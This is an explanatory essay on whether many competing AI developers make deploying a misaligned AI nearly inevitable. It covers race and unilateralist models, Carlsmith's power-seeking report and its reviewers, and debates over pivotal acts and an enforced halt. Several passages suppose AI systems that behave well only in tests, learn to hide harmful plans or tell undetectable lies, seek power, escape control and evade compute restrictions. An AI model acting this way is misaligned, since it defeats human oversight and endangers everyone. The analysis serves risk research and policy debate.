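# Will many capable developers make deployment of a misaligned AI nearly inevitable?

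## The question and two early models of it, 2012–2016

Companies and governments in several countries are building powerful AI systems, and none of them controls what the others release. If such a system can be dangerous and any developer can release one alone, it may not be enough for most developers to be careful, because one careless developer could still release a dangerous system. The worry is that with enough capable developers, such a release becomes close to inevitable. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI later became the main place where people debated this, but two formal models of the problem are older. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, worked on both between 2012 and 2016.

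In this debate, a misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A system that does exactly what a malicious user asks is dangerous but not misaligned. Deployment is the point at which a system leaves testing and gains real influence on the world. Usually a developer decides to deploy the system, but an escape from the test environment also counts.

People in the field often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes human extinction or some equally permanent ruin within a stated period. These estimates depend heavily on the period and the conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, on the assumption that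 companies go through the last stretch of AI progress at full speed. The probability that somebody deploys a misaligned AI is a different quantity. It must be at least as high as the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, since the catastrophe requires the deployment, and it could be far higher if developers usually notice the problem and shut the system down.

### The simplest argument

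Suppose n developers each have an independent chance p of deploying a dangerous system. The chance that none of them deploys one is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−p)^n. If p is 5%, that chance is 23% for 5 developers, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p, but people are persuaded by the structure of the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies a version of it to states, describing a "global Russian roulette" in which officials in several rival powers each tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

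The weak point is the assumption that developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods and read much of the same research, and if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy for most of them. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy and p is zero for every developer, and that otherwise p is 10%. The average risk per developer is still 5%, but the chance that at least one deploys a misaligned AI falls from 64% to 44% with 20 developers. With 50 developers it falls from 92% to just under 50%, and it stays below 50% however many more there are.

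These numbers are also invented, but the point is general. Extra developers add only to the part of the risk that differs between developers, such as a sloppy test or an unlucky training run. They don't change how likely the problem is to be hard. Someone who is 90% sure that it is hard should therefore put the risk at no more than 90%, however many developers there are, and may fairly call that "nearly inevitable". More developers can't justify that description for someone who thinks the problem is probably easy.

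The formula is also silent on why a developer would deploy something dangerous at all. The two Oxford models give different answers.

### The unilateralist's curse

One answer is honest error. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which had circulated in draft since 2013, considers a group in which any member can take a step alone that affects everyone. The members all want what is good for everyone and differ only in their estimates of whether the step is good. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high, and each member acts if their own estimate is positive. The paper's historical example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but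 had not.

Suppose the true value of the step is −1, so that it does harm, and the agents' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent wrongly takes the step when its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 58% with five agents and 82% with ten. This happens even though no agent is selfish or biased towards optimism, because the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken. As the group grows, the highest estimate overshoots by more, even while the average gets more accurate. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the item most.

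How much this matters for AI depends on how visible the harm is. If the true value is −3 instead of −1, the chance that at least one of ten agents makes the mistake is only about 1%, and with a hundred agents it is 13%. The curse matters when the damage is about as large as people's uncertainty about it. It therefore applies much better to a misaligned AI that passes its tests than to a plainly murderous one, which few well-meaning developers would be tempted to deploy. The risk also depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. With a true value of −1, if all ten agents relied on one flawed test and so shared a single error, the chance would fall to 16%.

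Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The obvious way to do this is to pool evidence before deciding, but that can be slow, people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to spread.

An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by estimating the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged against it. When true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the paper's best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, or above 1 if there are four. In the worked example, the higher threshold reduces the four agents' chance of a mistake from 50% to about 9%.

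Or agents can keep their private opinions but defer to the group when they act. A majority vote among the five agents above would approve the harmful step about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one would take it if each decided alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Deferring to national law is a weaker safeguard, because the outcome then depends on the most optimistic country instead of the most optimistic scientist.

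It is hard to decide who should get a vote. A vote limited to those able to take the step would leave out everyone who thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among leading AI companies would have this defect. "The Unilateralist's Curse" also points out that the curse works in reverse when one member can block something that needs everyone, such as a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory ratifies it. Requiring unanimous agreement to avoid the first problem could therefore create the reverse one.

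Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their principle. By its standard, many people who turned out to be right seem to have acted wrongly. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted no. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent. Neither reply is decisive, but the case for acting alone depends largely on other people being able to correct mistakes later, so it is much weaker for an AI system that nobody can recall.

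*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* raises a different objection, that people discuss the curse as if it affected all agents, when rational agents would allow for it. This is true, as the 2016 paper acknowledges. It is unclear whether real companies do allow for it, which would mean trusting their own safety case less because other companies had looked at a similar one and stopped.

The problems described so far are errors of judgement, whereas recklessness comes from differing values. A reckless developer may estimate the danger correctly and go ahead anyway, because it keeps the profit or power while everyone shares the loss. Pooling evidence corrects errors of judgement, but only a change in what the developer stands to gain or lose prevents recklessness. In practice, recklessness and error mix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company which delays a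 release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Such a company has a strong reason to interpret ambiguous test results as favourable.

### Racing to the Precipice

The other Oxford model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about competition between teams. Every team in the model knows how risky its choices are and takes the risk anyway.

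Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c−s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which ends the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1−s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1−e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

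The model's Nash equilibrium is the set of safety levels from which no team gains by moving alone. It is easiest to find when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s×e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is therefore 1−μ/(en), or zero at full safety.

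With μ and e both set to 1, the formula gives 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. When there are more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one that ends up carrying the risk, so each has less reason to hold back. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the figure to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', a team of capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en−e+1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every other team's capability, the top team's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity (e = 1), calculated from the paper's formulas. A high μ means that skill matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does.

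| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. The exception is the middle row at high μ, where five teams are safer than two. When teams know only their own strength, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

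Knowledge makes things worse in this table for a related reason. A team has no particular reason to gamble unless it knows it is weak, and even then the gamble matters only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever a single rival is close behind, which happens much more often than all the teams being weak. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

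In 1−(1−p)^n, each extra developer adds a deployment. In this model only the winner deploys, so an extra team instead changes how careful the winner is. If several developers deploy in turn, both effects operate, and the simple formula is too optimistic because it treats p as fixed while n grows.

### Later race models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two competing states, so the better performer wins only with some probability. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. At very high decisiveness, the model reproduces the 2013 results. As decisiveness falls, cutting corners on safety helps a state less, and risk generally falls too. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is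 above about 6. Below that level it is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up the race. The earlier finding that information is dangerous therefore applies to close races in which small leads decide the outcome, not to races in general.

They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. The more the loser's safety matters, the less either state invests in safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to a world in which many developers deploy, but it has only two states, so it can't show what adding a third or a tenth would do.

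Two papers from 2026 vary the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

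Gan estimates the risk in a similar race, in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, where it levels off because the labs are already going as fast as the model allows. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole rise comes from racing. The levels themselves deserve little trust, because the 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan tuned the strength of competition so that three labs would race at the pace that goes with it. The comparison between one careful lab and a common rule is more informative. With three labs, the risk drops from 75% to 57% if one of them slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, and to 6% if a rule binds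 all three to that pace.

Theorists disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it can't, however large the catastrophe. The winner and loser would suffer it equally, so it doesn't affect each player's choice between deploying first and coming second.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite result for two firms that can speed up, pause and react to each other at any time. When the risk is low, they race. At middling levels either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself, and when the risk is high enough perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. The result depends on whether one firm's restraint lowers the total danger, which it does if the rival is watching and would rather pause too, but not if the rival will deploy regardless. The model also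 reverses the 2013 warning about information, because hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain by letting a firm that cheats build up a longer lead before the other notices.

Similarity between systems capped the risk in the simple argument, but it can lead competing firms to deploy too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. A stronger correlation makes a premature rush to deploy more likely, because a firm whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, which makes deploying first more valuable. Firms in the model can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, but a developer might not be able to withdraw a misaligned AI.

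Nearly all of this work is theoretical. One exception is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a game. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how boards and governments behave, but the result counts against the more reassuring models, such as *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival avoids a risky technology unless it catches up.

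## Carlsmith's report and its reviewers, 2021–2023

The early models show how error and competition can lead someone to deploy a dangerous AI, but not how likely that is in the real world or how often it would end in catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives rough probabilities for the whole chain of events. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which asked other people to review it and give their own estimates. Carlsmith published their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where estimates of the overall risk range from one in five million to above 77%.

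The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also do agentic planning (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives) and have strategic awareness (they understand what they would gain from power over people). Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with the wrong objectives may have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-misaligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it will seek power in unintended ways on some input it meets once deployed. The term doesn't cover a system that would do so only in situations that never arise.

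The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that would be practically PS-misaligned but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy": 40%.
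4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, over $1 trillion in total: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The probabilities of the premises multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith calls this figure unstable. He got results from 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

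Carlsmith splits the claim that someone will deploy a misaligned AI between premises 3 and 4 of his six. The clause about attractiveness in premise 3 rules out systems too obviously broken for anyone to want. Premise 4 requires both that somebody deploys a misaligned system and that the result is a high-impact failure, the term used in the questionnaire for Carlsmith's reviewers. If a company deployed such a system and shut it down after it stole a few million dollars, that would not be enough to make premise 4 true. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is therefore a minimum for the chance of deployment given the first three premises. He gives no separate estimate of that chance.

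### Why anyone would deploy such a system

Carlsmith begins with reasons to expect that nobody would deploy a misaligned AI. People wouldn't fly if planes didn't reliably stay in the air, and they wouldn't buy a cleaning robot that killed the cat. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be very safe by the time they are common, perhaps safer than they should be, since they could have replaced human drivers sooner. He therefore worries mainly about systems that do well in testing and go wrong later.

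Whether a developer deploys such a system depends on how likely it thinks misalignment is and on what it stands to gain or lose. Profit, national power, prestige, the chance to cure diseases and the fear that a rival will go first all favour deployment. Even a misaligned system can bring some of these gains, because it may earn money for years before it causes trouble. The developer may also expect to contain the trouble. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, thought this analysis relied too heavily on rational cost-benefit reasoning and neglected bias. If he is right, developers will deploy more often than their own interests justify.

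Carlsmith identifies four things that make a bad decision more likely. The first is that the developer keeps the gains while everyone shares the harm, as with carbon emissions. Any single deployment may add only a little risk, so each developer can think its own choice reasonable while the total risk grows.

Another factor is the number of developers. Once a few can build APS systems, more will be able to over time unless somebody prevents it. A larger group will include more people who are overconfident, reckless or beyond the reach of regulators, though this hardly matters if alignment is easy for everyone. Carlsmith adds a danger that the simple formula leaves out. Developers who spend less on safety can spend more on capability, so the most powerful systems may end up with the least careful developers, even if nobody else cuts corners in response. But responsible developers may have more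 money and talent.

The more useful a dangerous AI system is, the harder it is to keep holding back from using it. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows that the chimps would take power if they got a good chance, but people would still use them in a pandemic, and a politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it. Deception could make caution even harder, since a system that has the goal of being deployed has a strong incentive to behave well in tests.

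Carlsmith admits that similar reasoning would predict disaster in industries where it hasn't happened. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market pressure stop them. This is a good reason not to trust the race models too far. But an AI, unlike a drug, might recognise when it is being tested and behave better during the test. A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, and a lax regulator in one country is a much bigger problem if the product can spread or copy itself.

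### Whether a warning would be enough

A misaligned deployment doesn't have to end in disaster, because people may notice the system's unintended power-seeking and stop it, which Carlsmith calls "correction." He expects early, weaker systems to produce warning shots, visible failures that people survive and can learn from. They are largely why he puts premise 4 at only 65%. People have held back from dangerous technology before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, fewer states have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have not gone ahead with human cloning.

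But he gives three reasons why warning shots might not be enough. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix can hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only lies they won't detect. More capable systems are better at judging what they can get away with, so the warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. And even if every careful developer understands the danger, others may carry on. For example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued.

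Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He doubts that a system even needs to look very safe before someone deploys it. He imagines a team that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing, although this may only have taught it to hide them. He also imagines a team that knows its system is unsafe but decides to deploy it because a government has already recklessly deployed a stolen or copied version, and the team thinks its own deployment would be less dangerous.

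This account requires only that alignment take longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and the moment when "someone else deploys one", which could happen even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard. Soares expects that gap to be short and thinks lengthening it would take more international coordination than the world can manage.

Carlsmith agrees that deployment under this kind of pressure is easy to imagine. He expects it to take longer, though, because new technology usually spreads slowly. Electricity and self-driving cars took years to catch on, and he doubts that an army would put its first advanced AI in charge of nuclear weapons. Bureaucracy and fear of new technology could cause useful delays even if nobody was thinking about alignment. Developers would also learn from limited deployments and withdraw systems that misbehaved, so he objects to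 picturing deployment as one big red button. This is a good reply if every serious developer moves slowly, but slow adoption by hospitals and armies does little to stop one impatient company.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what a large warning shot would achieve. Soares calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning about biological risk, and predicts that it won't even lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. AI has far richer defenders than that research does. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but notes that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters, provoked a strong reaction. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares concedes that such a disaster might bring about this response but doubts that it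 will happen, because few systems would be capable enough to do so much damage and still too weak to kill everyone.

The nuclear example shows that accidents can frighten governments into giving up something valuable, but it is weaker evidence that accidents can stop everyone. France and China kept building reactors after other countries had lost interest, and this did not make those countries much less safe. With a self-spreading AI, one such holdout could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

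Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made this his main complaint. He argued that the report's structure leads readers to ask whether a particular system will escape control, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which no actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity. He compared asking the second question to planning for a winning position in a board game instead of avoiding one bad move after another. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing aligned AI, but he agreed that such a state is necessary and that the report could have stressed it more. Lifland's point matters because small risks accumulate. A hypothetical 2% annual chance of disaster becomes about 55% over 40 years if the annual risk doesn't fall.

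### What the reviewers' numbers have in common

The table shows selected answers. The middle column multiplies the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 to give the implied chance of a high-impact failure by this route if APS systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. Soares's figures for the separate premises are off-the-cuff guesses. The superforecasters' row gives the May 2023 medians for 21 people with strong records in forecasting contests, who reviewed the report for the firm Good Judgment.

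| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | 3 and 4 together | Premise 5 | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 90% | 95% | 86% | 95% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 68% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 68% | 80% | 30% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 29% | 75% | 2% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 40% | 65% | 26% | 40% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 26% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 58% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
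| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 8% | 30% | 0.4% |

The pessimists agree with each other more than the optimists do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. Like Soares, he expects a poor response if they do come. The reviewers with low totals give quite different reasons, some of which conflict.

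Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, thinks that misaligned systems will probably be easier to build than aligned ones, but that warning shots and the reaction to them will prevent a high-impact failure. Anonymous 1 also rejects the comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. This directly challenges the argument that many capable developers make deployment nearly inevitable, but the challenge holds only as long as such systems stay expensive. Anonymous 1 gives premise 5 a 90% probability, which is about as pessimistic as Kokotajlo's view of what happens if the early safeguards fail.

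The philosopher David Wallace doubts that this situation will arise. He suspects that people won't know how to build APS systems until they understand AI motivation well, so developers who can build them would largely be able to align them. If he is wrong about that, he thinks a high-impact failure is almost certain. His 2% estimate also depends on giving APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. Assuming they will be feasible by then, his other figures imply 17%.

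Ben Garfinkel, in answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepts most of the case about deployment, including the argument from the number of developers. Garfinkel still puts premise 3 at 15%, because severe misalignment may be easy to avoid. Planes tend to crash unless engineers prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes, and nobody yet knows whether a dangerous AI is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers. Carlsmith answers that training may reward a system for behaving well when it is only waiting for a better opportunity, so the developers would not see the fault they were creating.

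Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in another copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, adopts Carlsmith's numbers for premises 3 and 4 but disagrees about what happens next. He argues that powerful agents with bad aims already exist, including China, and that their rivals keep them in check. Misaligned AIs would face other AIs, armies and governments that could cut off their computing power, by intercepting chip shipments or bombing data centres if necessary. He also thinks society is too cautious about new technology, not too reckless, and notes that no country ran human challenge trials of coronavirus vaccines in 2020, despite the advantage it could have gained.

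Carlsmith replies that if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. These systems might well compete with each other, but humans compete with each other too, and that has not given chimpanzees any power. Ordering one misaligned system to fight another is also risky, because its owner would have to give it more resources and more freedom to act. Carlsmith also doubts the plan to control computing power, because running a trained system takes much less computing power than training one, and a capable system could hide or persuade people to help.

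This exchange implies that the number of developers affects both the chance of a bad deployment and the chance of correcting it. If developers' failures are independent, most of the others should have aligned systems to use against a misaligned one. If the failures share a cause, extra developers add less to the chance of a bad deployment, but correction is harder because there may be no aligned systems to help. It makes no sense in either case to raise the probability of deployment to near certainty and leave the chance of correction unchanged.

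The superforecasters are the clearest example of people who take misalignment seriously and still expect to survive it. They rate premise 3 higher than Carlsmith does but give premise 5 only a 5% probability. Carlsmith said their estimates changed his view somewhat and their written arguments very little. It is hard to know how much to trust them here, because forecasters build their track records on events that resolve within a few years.

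### The effect on p(doom)

Replacing Carlsmith's figures with Soares's in steps shows how much each disagreement matters. Changing premise 4 from 65% to 95% raises the overall probability from 5.1% to 7.5%. Changing premise 3 to 90% as well raises it to 17%, and then changing premise 5 to 95% raises it to 40%. Using Soares's figures for the other three premises as well brings it to 69%.

Being certain of premises 3 and 4 would therefore roughly triple the estimated risk, and being certain of premise 5 would more than double it again. Someone certain of 3 and 4 believes that a misaligned deployment and a trillion-dollar failure are bound to follow once people can build APS systems and want to. If they share Carlsmith's other views, their p(doom) is still only 20%, or 38% if they are also certain of premises 1 and 2. To go much higher, they must also believe that correction will probably fail.

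Soares has a more general objection to the arithmetic, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step something near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. People also forget to update their estimate for each premise on the earlier ones being true. If the first four premises have come true, AI is probably dangerous and institutions are probably weak, so the fifth should look much likelier than it does today. Soares shows how the same method could make survival look unlikely. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, then giving these conditions chances of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves only a 22.5% chance.

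Carlsmith answers that some arguments do have many parts. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability, and dividing it into steps only makes this clear. He thinks his own argument needs at least three separate claims: that AI arrives, that alignment is hard and that people fail to cope. He doubts that humanity needs all three conditions in the version about survival.

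The reviewers' answers suggest that the fallacy is real but limited. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, well below his stated 65%. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, and in the comments on the collected reviews Garfinkel admitted expecting something closer to 2%. Soares gets 69% from six steps and 77% from three. That difference is too small to explain why he is so far from Carlsmith's 5%. They differ mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether anyone could stop a misaligned system after its release.

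## Arguments since 2022 about what to do if someone will deploy anyway

Since 2022, people who expect that someone will eventually deploy a dangerous AI have used that expectation to justify very different plans. Some argue that the first careful developer should disable everyone else's projects, and others argue for a worldwide ban. The founders of several AI companies concluded instead that they should build the technology themselves before someone worse did. Each plan also depends on other assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

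### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the general abilities of a human, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works. He argues that the ability to build a world-ending system will spread because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that five other developers would have this ability within two years of the first. If all the large developers held back, smaller ones would eventually catch up, so restraint would only delay such a system. Building only weak, safe systems wouldn't help either, he writes, because it wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

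He concludes that the first group to align a powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that ends the danger of anyone else deploying a world-ending AI. His example is burning every GPU in the world, which he doesn't recommend but gives as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because any AI able to stop every other developer could do terrible damage if it were misaligned. He thinks the pivotal act is a standard that alignment research must meet, but he doesn't expect it to work as a plan because he doubts that anyone can align such a system in time.

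The claim about restraint is mostly right if nothing else changes, but delay is useful if people spend it studying alignment or negotiating. In Gan's race model, one of three labs slowing down alone still lowers the risk, though by much less than a rule for all three. The argument that a pivotal act is therefore needed also assumes that only a single decisive move could make the world safe.

Two months before Yudkowsky published his list, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) reported in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first lab with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down the rest. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them probably will. But he doesn't think the first lab has to stop them itself, because well before it has AGI, it will probably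 have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A lab planning one would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would avoid the lab, and its staff would start to distrust each other as it grew. If it acquired a powerful technology, the lab would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves. Those rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety and race harder. In the 2013 race model, this amounts to an increase in enmity, which makes every team less careful.

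Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) instead proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" combining a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies could design, build and install different parts of it, so no single group would be trying to change the whole world at once.

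The best reply to Critch is that he lists the difficulties of acting alone but doesn't argue that they are anywhere near as great as the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. A commenter named John made this point in the discussion under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, and Critch answered that John was judging the act without counting the harm that comes from intending it. This is fair, but it doesn't settle which option is better. Someone who gives joint action a 1% chance of success and unilateral action a 5% chance would have to believe that this harm cancels most of the 5% before preferring joint action.

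Yudkowsky replied that Critch's immune system sounds less frightening only because Critch leaves it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what a system based in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. Spreading the work among many institutions may reduce the fear that one lab will seize control, but someone would still have to overrule those who refuse.

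Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided (*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, 2022). He expects aligned systems to reduce the danger gradually. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up the resources and opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

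This is mathematically possible. The 2% annual risk in the earlier example kept adding up because it stayed constant. If it halved each year instead, the total would never exceed 4%, however long reckless developers kept operating. It is unclear whether the danger would fall that fast, and Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. One of Critch's readers suggested that a leading safe project could protect people with vaccines and deter attacks, but then noted that a less cautious project might overtake it.

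Christiano also thinks that a lab strong enough to destroy everyone else's chips would be strong enough to dictate terms to the whole world, and that governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. He agrees that "don't build powerful AI" is a very hard policy to achieve, since countries have often failed to cooperate when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. But he thinks its chance of success is still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of the chance of survival, so on Yudkowsky's own numbers, trying to change policy looked like the better option.

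### An enforced halt

MIRI later made a similar change. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up AI, because they assumed a more intelligent system would be more moral. It switched to alignment around 2003, and in 2020 Soares wrote that its 2017 research push had largely failed. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it made an international halt its main aim in 2023, partly because it had lost more hope in technical solutions and partly because the public and politicians had reacted better than it expected. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but more likely to succeed than any other plan. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* says the halt would have to last "a very long time".

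In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that restraint only buys time unless progress in both hardware and software halts completely across the whole Earth. Between 2022 and 2024, he and his colleagues kept the same view of what would happen without a halt, but they came to see a halt as less hopeless than aligning an AI that could carry out a pivotal act.

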